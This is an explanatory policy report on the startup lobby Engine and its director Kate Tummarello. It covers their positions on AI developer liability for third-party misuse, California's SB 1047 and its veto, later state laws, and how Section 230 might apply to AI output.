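# Kate Tummarello and Engine on AI Liability, Section 230 and Developer Responsibility

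## Engine, Kate Tummarello and the legal background

Engine is an American nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy for startups, and Kate Tummarello is its executive director. One of the issues it works on is who should pay when someone uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm. Engine argues that the law should target harmful uses and the people responsible for them. It opposes holding a model's developer (whoever trains the model, or substantially changes one) liable for what a third party later does with it. It argues that such broad liability would hurt small companies most and leave AI development to large ones. People who want liability as a safety measure reply that a developer who has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and is often best placed to do so.

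### What Engine is and who pays for it

Engine launched in 2011 and consists of two legal bodies. According to Engine's legal page, the Engine Research Foundation does research, advises startups and runs public awareness campaigns, while Engine Advocacy lobbies officials and lawmakers directly. They are separate because US tax law lets a charity like the foundation offer its donors a tax deduction but limits its lobbying. Engine Advocacy has a different tax status, so it can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction.

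Engine has no members. In its *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025), it contrasts itself with trade associations, which answer to members, and with investors, who have portfolio companies to look after. It also concedes that "no one can credibly speak for all of 'Little Tech.'" Engine interviews founders, publishes the interviews and quotes them in its filings. The founders' complaints are often specific, but no startup votes on Engine's positions, and Engine chooses whom to quote, so the testimony is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

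Engine's funding is harder to trace because the available figures for its lobbying arm don't name donors. ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy*, a compilation of tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $812,360 for that arm, nearly all from contributions, and spending of about $975,000. Its yearly revenue ranged from roughly $720,000 to $1.6 million between 2013 and 2024. For the charitable arm, Cause IQ, another compiler of tax data, lists a $120,000 grant from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation and a $495,495 grant from Engine Advocacy, the lobbying arm.

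Google is Engine's corporate donor on record. *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, found that Google had disclosed funding Engine every year since 2013, though neither party gave the amount. The Intercept (2018), reporting on that study, added that Engine's three founders had all worked at Google and that the two organisations shared a lobbying firm. Oracle, then fighting Google in court, confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it helped fund the watchdog's Google Transparency Project. Oracle's support is a reason to read the study's tone with some suspicion, but not to doubt that Google funded Engine, since Google itself disclosed this.

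This evidence ends in 2018, and the later tax data do not show whether Google still pays. It is also unclear which liability rule would benefit Google more. Google develops AI models, so it would gain from a rule that spared developers from liability. But if Engine is right that broad liability shuts out small rivals, Google would gain something from that too.

### Tummarello's role and her own words

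Tummarello covered technology policy for Politico, The Hill and Communications Daily, then worked on privacy and government surveillance at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, according to her SXSW conference biography, *Kate Tummarello*. She joined Engine in 2017 and became its policy director in 2019, according to Competition Policy International's *Kate Tummarello*, and the tax filing for 2020 lists her as executive director. Her subjects included intermediary liability, the law on when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post. Engine's position on AI developers is similar in many ways to its position on those services.

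Tummarello gave her view of AI rules in an Engine statement on the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act, a bill that Representatives Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, announced in March 2026. She said Congress needs "a firm grasp of the realities faced by AI startups" before it can pass sound laws "both regulating and promoting the development of AI". She assumes AI will be regulated, and does not mention liability.

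The U.S. Congress's *Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department commission a study of the funding, tax credits, hiring and exposure to federal policy of AI firms with 250 or fewer employees. It sets no rules for AI. Congress would learn a fair amount from the study about how rules burden startups, but very little about the harm those rules prevent, because the study would not measure harm to the public.

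Most of Engine's more detailed arguments come from people other than Tummarello. Nathan Lindfors, its policy director, signed the letter against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and wrote an explainer on AI policy with a colleague, Min Jun Jung. Engine's 2023 filing to the Commerce Department names Engine Advocacy and its counsel, Phil Malone of a Stanford Law School clinic. The weekly news digests and many of the blog posts have no byline. Tummarello runs the organisation and presumably supports all of this, but the wording and reasoning are Engine's, and it would be a mistake to quote them as hers.

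### Who pays for a fraud

Suppose a startup licenses a language model from a larger company and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to write customer-service messages. One of the startup's customers then uses the product to pose as a bank and defraud a retired woman of $40,000. Lawyers and lobbyists call this downstream misuse, meaning that a third party causes the harm after the developer has released the model.

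She can sue the customer for fraud. She would have to prove that he knowingly made a false statement and meant her to rely on it, and that she reasonably did so and lost money as a result. The law supports her claim, but recovering the money may be hard if he is abroad, can't be traced or has spent it. The other possible defendants are the startup and the company that trained the original model. The startup is a deployer because it used the model in a product. Depending on how a statute defines the terms, the fine-tuning may make it a developer too.

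Under **negligence**, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. She has some evidence of a breach if the startup ignored complaints about customers impersonating banks, but she probably loses if it vetted its customers and blocked the obvious abuses. The claim against the original company is harder still. She would need to identify what it should have done differently and show that this would have stopped the fraud, even though the fraudster could perhaps have used another model or typed the messages himself. A court may also hold that his crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it, and courts are often reluctant to award damages between strangers for purely financial loss.

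Under **strict liability**, she would not have to prove that the startup was careless, and its vetting would no longer be a defence. She would still have to prove causation and loss, and that the rule covers the startup. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of activities, and the textbook example is blasting with explosives. A language model does not fit that list well, so strict liability for misuse would probably require a new statute.

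**Product liability** holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products, including products with inadequate warnings. It is only partly strict. Strict liability applies to manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the rest, but her complaint would be about design. In 1998 the American Law Institute published guidance on design claims that judges often follow almost as if it were statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the guidance moved these claims to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. In practice, she would have to point to a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that refused to write in the name of a bank, and show that its benefits outweighed its costs.

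She would face other obstacles. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and product liability exists mainly to compensate for injury and damaged property, so a claim for lost savings fits it poorly. If the startup's fine-tuning weakened refusals that the original company had built in, that company can also argue that the model did not have the defect when the company released it.

"Developer liability" can mean different things for the same startup, depending on the legal rule. A careful firm has much to fear from strict liability and less from negligence, though even under negligence it has to pay lawyers to show that it was careful. The country has no national AI liability law, as The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* points out, so the rule depends largely on the state. The White House published a framework in March 2026 that opposes holding developers responsible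 for misuse by third parties, but it does not bind courts.

### The programme of 2023

Engine set out its general approach on June 12, 2023, in comments to a Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to make AI systems accountable. Engine Advocacy (2023) argues that the costs of regulation hurt startups more than large firms. Training a model takes data, storage and computing power, which already favours firms with capital. A large firm can absorb the added cost of regulation, but a startup has to accept a thinner margin or raise its prices and lose customers to a bigger supplier. Startups that only build on other companies' models suffer too, because those models become more expensive.

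Engine therefore asked the government to start from existing law. It wanted agencies to work out how the statutes they already enforce apply to AI, publish guidance, and add new rules only where there is a gap. One reason is that lawmakers have trouble defining AI. Engine pointed to three bills from 2017 and 2018 that each defined it differently. Jung and Lindfors write in *Startups and AI policy* that civil rights and consumer protection law already deal with much of what worries people, such as discrimination and deceptive practices.

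Engine argues that any new duties should apply only to "truly high-risk uses". For example, facial recognition software that helps a shopper fit glasses should not face the same compliance rules as facial recognition software for the police. This is sensible, but it requires somebody to know the use in advance. The company that trains a general-purpose model often does not, and no customer declares the uses that safety advocates worry about most, such as help with a cyberattack.

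Licensing was the proposal Engine liked least. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested to Congress a month earlier that a government agency should license AI companies. Engine replied that mandatory licensing or certification would create a "regulatory moat" around the firms already in the market. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence in the filing is weaker. It relies heavily on a 2022 survey of more than 100 European startups and investors about the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation, and 16% of the startups said they would consider halting development or moving out of the EU. These were predictions by companies with an interest in the outcome, and saying they would consider such steps did not commit them to taking any.

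Jung and Lindfors reject the obvious compromise of exempting small firms from the heavier rules. They call a size threshold a "crutch", an admission by lawmakers that a rule is too heavy for most companies, and argue that it penalises startups for growing past it. This is a surprisingly hard position for an organisation that advocates for small companies, since many of them would never reach the threshold. It makes sense mainly if one cares most about the few that grow very large.

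Engine proposed voluntary audits, with a safe harbor, meaning some legal protection, for companies that took part. It based the idea partly on an Ohio cybersecurity law. Under that law, a business that follows a recognised security standard gains a defence if someone later sues it over a data breach. Under a similar rule for AI, the startup in the fraud case could have its safeguards audited and then use the audit as a defence against a claim of carelessness.

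But a company that faces no serious risk of a lawsuit has little reason to pay for an audit in exchange for legal protection. The safe harbor, Engine's preferred alternative to mandates, therefore depends on companies facing a fair amount of liability without it, and becomes less effective as lawmakers reduce that liability. The filing does not address this problem or discuss liability for what third parties do with a model.

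The rest of the programme is less contentious. Engine wanted consistent rules across states and countries, "sandboxes" where companies can test products under relaxed rules, and public funding for computing power and data that startups could share.

### What had changed by 2026

Engine released its 2026 policy agenda in late January 2026. In the announcement, Engine (2026) named AI as one of the subjects dominating policy debate and observed that the states had moved ahead of Congress, but took no position on liability. Its position on liability appears in an unsigned post on state legislation, *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*.

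The post keeps much of the 2023 programme, but not the offer of a safe harbor. Engine still opposes compulsory third-party audits and wants to spare low-risk uses. The emphasis has shifted because states had by then taken up the idea of regulating by risk. Colorado passed a law on AI in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and Engine objects that the definitions in such laws also cover tools that merely assist a human decision-maker. By July, in Engine's *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026), the call for consistent rules had become a call for predictable federal policy and continued access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

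Engine calls bills that would make developers liable for downstream misuse "the most egregious versions" of the high-risk approach. It argues that startups would face lawsuits over "factors outside of their control" and that the companies supplying their models would build fewer or withdraw existing ones, especially open-source models. Engine is milder about laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Those laws add costs that developers may pass on, but Engine considers audits and badly designed liability greater threats.

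This does not obviously follow from starting with existing law. Engine objects to bills that would stretch consumer protection and civil rights statutes "beyond bad actors", and in that sense it is defending current law. But current law also includes negligence, which already allows the defrauded woman to sue the startup, or the company whose model the startup tuned, if she can prove carelessness. Engine's phrase "poorly-tailored liability regimes" leaves room for a well-tailored one, but the post does not describe one or distinguish developers who took reasonable precautions from those who took none.

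## SB 1047 and liability for harm done with a model

California's SB 1047 distinguished between developers who took reasonable precautions and those who took none. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to stop the most powerful AI models from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or by acting on their own. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Engine opposed it in a letter arguing that liability for a few large developers would hurt startups that never train a large model.

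Part of the dispute arose because people were reading different drafts of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions. The most important are the March 20 draft, which required a safety determination before training; the July 3 draft, which was current when Engine wrote on August 6; and the final text, which includes further changes from August.

### What the final bill required

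The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who did that much fine-tuning took on all the duties of a developer. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), no publicly disclosed model was large enough to qualify in July 2024.

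SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required a yearly independent audit.

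SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a human did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A $40,000 bank-impersonation fraud falls far short of critical harm, so the bill would not have helped the defrauded woman, though it would have left her existing claims intact.

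Only the attorney general could sue a developer over these safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. After a catastrophe, the damages could far exceed the penalty.

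### Engine's letter

Writing to Wiener on August 6, Engine (2024) argued that the bill required a safety determination before training and attached steep penalties to that determination instead of to "problematic end uses or users". Engine said that certifying a model's safety at that stage would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst", because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

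Engine expected developers to respond to SB 1047 by moving into other kinds of AI work or out of California. It thought open-source models would suffer most, and that startups would lose as a result. Startups buy access to models, so they benefit when developers compete on price and quality. They also build on open models, which spare them the most expensive part of development. Wiener expected the bill to reach only a handful of developers, but Engine replied that this ignored the effect on everyone who depends on them.

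### Whether developers had to certify safety before training

As of March 2024, SB 1047 required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The developer had to certify that determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

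By early June the determination had become optional, and a developer who made it was exempt from most of the duties. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was still a "catch-22", because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was allowed to train it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quoted this complaint and proposed amendments that would remove the exemption. The committee heard the bill on June 18, seven weeks before Engine's letter.

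Engine's lead objection was out of date. Under the July text, as Orrick describes it, a developer filed its certificate of compliance up to 30 days after releasing the model, so it had time to test the model first. Engine could have made a weaker objection, because the committee's amendments still required a protocol, written before training, that gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a dangerous model. Writing the protocol takes some foresight, but it is a plan for managing risk, which the developer can revise. Engine nevertheless repeated its original claim a year later in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), describing SB 1047 as "requiring a safety determination at the outset".

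### How much misuse developers would answer for

The bill did not make developers liable for all misuse of their models. In the final text, most of the duties required reasonable care, the same standard used in negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The July text used similar standards, such as reasonable safeguards and unreasonable risk. If a terrorist had used a covered model despite good safeguards, the developer would have had a strong defence under either version.

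The ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" is harder to classify because it did not mention care. A developer could in principle have tested a model diligently, missed a danger and still broken the rule. A court might well have read reasonable care into the word "unreasonable", but the text did not require that reading.

Wiener made the bill sound narrower than it was. In a public letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But the June amendments already allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe, and under the final text a violation that injured one person could bring a penalty. He was more accurate in pointing out that anyone harmed by a model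 can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model cost.

Engine's best evidence on misuse comes from the analysis by the Assembly committee, which supported the bill. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over that range. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It also cited OpenAI's own guidance, which indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards at trivial cost, and the original developer would have to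 show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this.

The final text of SB 1047 may have reduced the problem, apparently through a drafting error. It defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as one whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, it excluded models fine-tuned for less. Developers still had to plan for the risks of later modification.

### Whether startups would have lost access to models

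Wiener answered critics mainly by saying that startups were exempt. He wrote that only "large labs" spend $100 million on training a model, and that those labs had already promised to do safety testing. The Assembly committee also denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, disputed the exemption in an August 2 letter. It said that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. That may be true of a few companies it funds, but they are very different from the small firms that Engine usually describes. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This seems wrong, because the duties applied to developers, and a startup did not become a developer by doing a little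 fine-tuning.

None of this answers Engine's argument, which holds even if every startup is exempt. A startup that rents a model or downloads one for free is worse off if the developer stops offering it, regardless of whom the law regulates. In his letter, Wiener discusses the direct burden on startups at length but says much less about this indirect one.

The indirect argument is most convincing for open-weight models. Engine does not explain why, but the likely reason is that a company selling access to a model earns money from each customer, can watch for abuse and can cut off an abuser. A company that gives the model away earns nothing directly from a download and can't take it back, so the same legal risk is more likely to deter open release. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to models still under the developer's control, which removed the fear of a compulsory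 "kill switch" in open models, but developers still had to guard against misuse of released copies. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that Meta, which publishes the Llama models, said it was still worried about open-source innovation.

The effect would not have been immediate, because the open models that startups were using in 2024 were too small to be covered. But Andreessen Horowitz said that training Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1-405B, took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and cited an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, Meta's next big release could have been a covered model.

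Engine's letter names no developer that planned to withhold a model and does not estimate how many models would have been withheld. The evidence from companies is mixed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had announced they would not make AI models available on their devices and platforms in the European Union, which at least shows that large companies will hold products back from a big market. But Anthropic proposed in a letter to state Assembly member Buffy Wicks that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause instead of on enforcement before any harm occurs, the Los Angeles Times reported. So one likely target of the bill preferred liability to earlier enforcement, although Anthropic sold access to its models and had no open releases to protect.

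Moving out of California would probably have helped developers less than Engine suggested. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. That test does not appear in the bill's text, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Still, California's laws in other areas, such as privacy, cover out-of-state companies that sell to Californians, and few AI developers would want to give up those customers.

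If a developer had held back a model because it couldn't show that the model was reasonably safe from use in a mass-casualty attack, SB 1047 would have done what its supporters wanted. To count withheld models against the bill, Engine needs to show that liability would also have kept safe models off the market. This is plausible for open models, given the fine-tuning problem, but Engine asserted it without showing it.

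### Thresholds and public computing

Engine called SB 1047's computing thresholds "arbitrary". Computing gets cheaper and models get better, so regulators would have to keep changing the thresholds, and might lower them to cover more companies. Engine wanted the state to regulate harmful outputs or high-risk applications instead.

Cheaper computing would have taken models trained from scratch out of the bill. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations but cost only $60 million was exempt, and only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold. Engine had a better case on fine-tuning, because the July text set no minimum cost for it, as Andreessen Horowitz also noticed. When 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million. After a tenfold fall in prices, it would cost $3 million, which many startups can raise. The final text largely fixed this by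 adding a $10 million minimum.

Engine liked CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give startups and researchers cheaper access to computing power, but asked the legislature to pursue it through another bill, SB 893. The final text of SB 1047 would have created just a consortium to design the cluster, and only if a later budget provided the money.

### The veto and the laws that followed

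The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but Newsom still vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). He objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whatever the risk. He also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

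Engine welcomed Newsom's veto within days in *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches*. It said the bill had discouraged open models by making developers "potentially responsible for uses of their models by others", and asked for voluntary guidance, training for AI workers, and computing power and data for startups. Newsom's complaint about basic functions fits Engine's preference for regulating by risk, but his warning about smaller models fits much less well, because a law based on that warning would reach more startups than SB 1047 would have.

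Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It sets no standard of care and does not make developers pay for harm that others do with their models. Engine expected it to add cost and uncertainty, though less than SB 1047 would have.

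Engine was harsher about the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, saying it "misguidedly holds developers of foundation models responsible for harms". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are for breaking rules on safety plans and incident reports, so Engine's objection about liability for misuse mostly does not apply to the enacted law.

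## Section 230 and the misuse of AI by third parties

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has shielded online services from most claims over content that someone else provided, which is a version of the protection Engine wants for AI developers. Engine has defended Section 230 in Congress and before the Supreme Court. It does not seem to have argued outright that if a website isn't liable for what its users post, a developer shouldn't be liable for what its users do with a model. That argument is an obvious one, but the wording of Section 230 supports it less well than one might expect.

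### How Section 230 works

The central provision, subsection (c)(1), is a single sentence, which Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* quotes in full. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The protection has three conditions. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, and nearly any website or app qualifies as one. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content, as a libel claim does. The content must come from someone else. A company that helps to create or develop the content, even in part, counts as an information content provider and loses the protection. The law also has exceptions, notably for federal criminal prosecutions and intellectual property claims.

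Congress passed Section 230 after two court decisions gave websites a reason not to moderate. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, was not liable for it. In 1995 a New York court found that Prodigy could be liable because it did moderate. Section 230 removed that reason not to moderate, and subsection (c)(2) separately protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith.

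### Engine's defence of the law

In May 2024, Tummarello testified before a House subcommittee against letting Section 230 expire. Tummarello (2024), in *Testimony of Kate Tummarello*, described a startup that lets people review how accessible public places are. Suppose a wheelchair user writes that a restaurant has no accessible restroom, and the restaurant sues the site. The restaurant's own complaint shows that a user wrote the review, so the site can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the outset under Section 230. Without Section 230, the case might turn on whether the review was true and what the site knew about it. Both sides would then have to exchange documents and question witnesses, with the site paying its lawyers throughout.

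Tummarello said that defending such a suit costs tens of thousands of dollars with Section 230 and hundreds of thousands without it. The average seed-stage startup has about $55,000 a month to cover all its expenses. A small site may therefore delete a review to avoid a lawsuit it would have won. In an older primer, Engine argues that the law is useful to startups only if they can invoke it early, because a startup facing a trial will almost always try to settle.

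Tummarello called Section 230 "a faster, more efficient way to reach an inevitable legal conclusion". Courts had already accepted before 1996 that a bookstore can't know what is on every page it sells, and in her view Section 230 just gets websites to the same result sooner. This understates the law's effect, because Section 230 also protects services that knew about harmful material, and that outcome was not inevitable. Before 1996, a distributor that knew about specific harmful material and did nothing could be liable. Carson (2026) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* that a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997 that Section 230 protects a platform even after someone has notified it. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI companies to face liability, and the legal history supports him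 on this point.

Tummarello had already made the general case for Section 230 when Engine filed briefs in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case on the law. In a statement published by Engine, she said that "every startup that hosts user content" needs it. For the law's anniversary in February 2026, Engine argued in *30 years of Section 230 supporting user expression online, despite continued scrutiny* that without Section 230, websites would either remove too much or stop moderating altogether. The anniversary piece does not discuss AI. Tummarello's testimony mentions AI only as a tool that helps startups find problematic posts but still needs human reviewers.

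### The comparison with AI developers

Engine does not mention Section 230 in its main texts on AI, including Jung and Lindfors's explainer, the July 2023 Comments of Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship on national AI strategy, and the 2026 post on state bills. It comes closest in two documents from 2024. The AI chapter of its *Startup Policy Playbook* recommends "affirming longstanding IP and intermediary liability frameworks", and its policy agenda for that year calls for maintaining such frameworks. Neither document says that these frameworks cover AI developers, and the wording could just as well refer to startups that host user content and also use AI.

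In comments that Tummarello submitted to the Copyright Office in October 2023, Engine compared general-purpose AI models to video recorders. Engine (2023) argued that developers should not be liable when a user directs such a model to produce something that infringes copyright. It relied on *Sony v. Universal*, the 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court let Sony sell home video recorders, even though buyers could use them to infringe, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so its absence from this filing means little.

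A developer is arguably more like Sony than like a host, because it supplies a tool rather than passing on what somebody else has made. But the Sony comparison fits developers of open-weight models better than companies that run chatbots, because Sony had no control over a recorder after selling it.

The comparison with Section 230 is inferred from two positions that Engine holds separately, that websites should not be liable for users' posts and that AI developers should not be liable for users' crimes. Engine gives closely matching reasons for both. It defends websites against suits over user content "they don't have control over", and it objects to suits against AI startups over "factors outside of their control". It expects that liability would lead websites to delete lawful posts and developers to withhold useful models. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), which opposes New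 York's RAISE Act, adds that developers of open-source models have "even less control" over what people do with them.

### Four test cases

If a user has a chatbot write a false story accusing a neighbour of theft and then posts it on a forum, Section 230 protects the forum from the neighbour's libel claim. The claim is about publishing, and the user provided the post, whatever software they used to write it. Even Carson accepts that the law may still cover a service that hosts what its users made with AI.

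Section 230 would protect the forum less if its own AI rewrote the post. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases, describes two lawsuits against Meta, *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), over AI tools that enhance or revise content, particularly advertising. The federal court in northern California distinguished publishing material from contributing to it, and treated how much contribution is too much as a question of fact.

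If a chatbot quotes a libel from a web page, the page's author provided the words, and the claim is again about publishing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Tummarello's former employer, compares this to a search engine. According to EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230*, the law protects the company if the AI only aggregates existing information, even if it is defamatory.

But chatbots often paraphrase as well as quote. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) points out that Google's AI overviews rewrite other people's words, much as a newspaper article does. A faithful paraphrase of a libel is a hard case, because the wording is new but the accusation came from the source. If the paraphrase turns "was accused of theft" into "stole", the AI has added the damaging part, and the company probably loses its protection.

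When a chatbot invents an accusation that appears in no source, the content comes from the company that runs it, not from another provider. EFF agrees that Section 230 therefore does not apply, even though the claim is about publishing. To hold the company liable, the victim still has to prove libel, which usually includes showing some fault on the company's part. It is also not always clear who invented what. In the neighbour's case, the user asked for the accusation and the chatbot supplied the details. EFF considers such mixtures a grey area, in which courts have to ask whether the AI materially contributed to what made the output harmful.

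Suppose a criminal has a model write malware and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Section 230 probably gives the developer no defence. The hospital would argue that the developer released a dangerous tool without reasonable safeguards, which is a claim about design and supply, not publication. It therefore hardly matters that the criminal and the model both arguably had a part in providing the code. A developer could reply that code is information too, but the damage comes from running the code, not from anyone reading it.

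The woman defrauded by the fake bank is in a similar position. An email service that only carried the fraudster's messages could invoke Section 230, but the startup whose model wrote them would struggle to do so, because its model helped create the messages and she claims that the startup took too little care.

The analogy works best for the forum, which is not an AI developer, and worst for malware, which is much closer to the misuse that Engine worries about. Engine could still rely on the policy behind Section 230 rather than its text. Part of that policy applies to AI, since a developer can't check every request, just as a website can't check every post. But a developer can train a model to refuse a whole class of requests, while a website has to judge posts one at a time, so it seems fair to expect more of the developer, at least until someone removes those refusals by fine-tuning the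 model.

### Whether Section 230 should cover AI output

Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, argue that it does not protect AI companies for what their products generate, because applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content" (Wyden and Cox, 2023). Carson reaches the same conclusion because the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs, and so bears much of the responsibility for the answer.

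The lawyer Jess Miers has argued that Section 230 does cover AI output, according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. On that view, a blanket exclusion would take away protection that AI companies already have. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such an exclusion in June 2023. Their *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* would have waived immunity for claims "related to generative artificial intelligence". Under a rule that broad, a forum that uses AI only to translate its users' posts might face suits over what the users wrote.

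The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further than Engine has, arguing in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that generative AI needs Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023. A coalition that included EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), and Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

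EFF opposed the bill but did not claim that Section 230 protects all AI output. It would leave the mixed cases to the courts, because it thinks Congress would struggle to write a good rule before judges have worked through some examples. This is probably the best way to get the law right, but it does little to reassure a startup. Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that courts had yet to decide how Section 230 applies to features built on recent generative AI, and the Meta rulings suggest that the answer will often depend on disputed facts. A defence that depends on disputed facts rarely ends a case early, so even if courts extend Section 230 to some AI output, a startup may not get the early dismissal that Engine values most.

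### The White House proposal

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Engine welcomed this clause in *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress*, calling such penalties "a problem that has arisen in multiple states, including Colorado".

The clause would apply roughly where Section 230 does not. It would cover the malware case because the criminal is a third party who broke the law, whether or not the hospital's claim is about publishing. It would not cover the invented libel, where there may be no third party who did anything unlawful. It would restrain only the states, whereas Section 230 also limits federal civil claims. It protects developers, so the startup in the fraud case would benefit only if Congress defined "developer" to include companies that fine-tune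 someone else's model.

The clause's effect depends on what "penalize" means. If it means only fines and other enforcement by state officials, the defrauded woman could still sue. If it also covers damages, the clause would remove most of victims' claims against developers, because negligence and product liability are mainly state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* uses the broader meaning, describing the clause as a recommendation that states not hold developers liable. That reading would also weaken liability as a safety incentive, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) ranks liability as possibly one of the strongest such incentives.

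It is also unclear when a penalty is "for" someone else's conduct. If a developer ignored repeated warnings that criminals were using its model to write malware, a court could hold it liable for its own carelessness rather than for their crimes. Under that interpretation, the clause would leave negligence law largely unchanged, but the developer would argue that it was being penalized for the criminals' conduct.

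Engine's post doesn't address either ambiguity. It treats the clause as part of preemption, meaning that federal law would override state AI laws, and Engine wants Congress to pair this with a "robust—but balanced" federal rulebook. In comments to the Commerce Department on open models, Engine (2024) pointed out that using AI to break the law "is still illegal" and that enforcement agencies can act. Such enforcement can punish the criminal but doesn't compensate the victim.

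### Carson's objection to a new immunity

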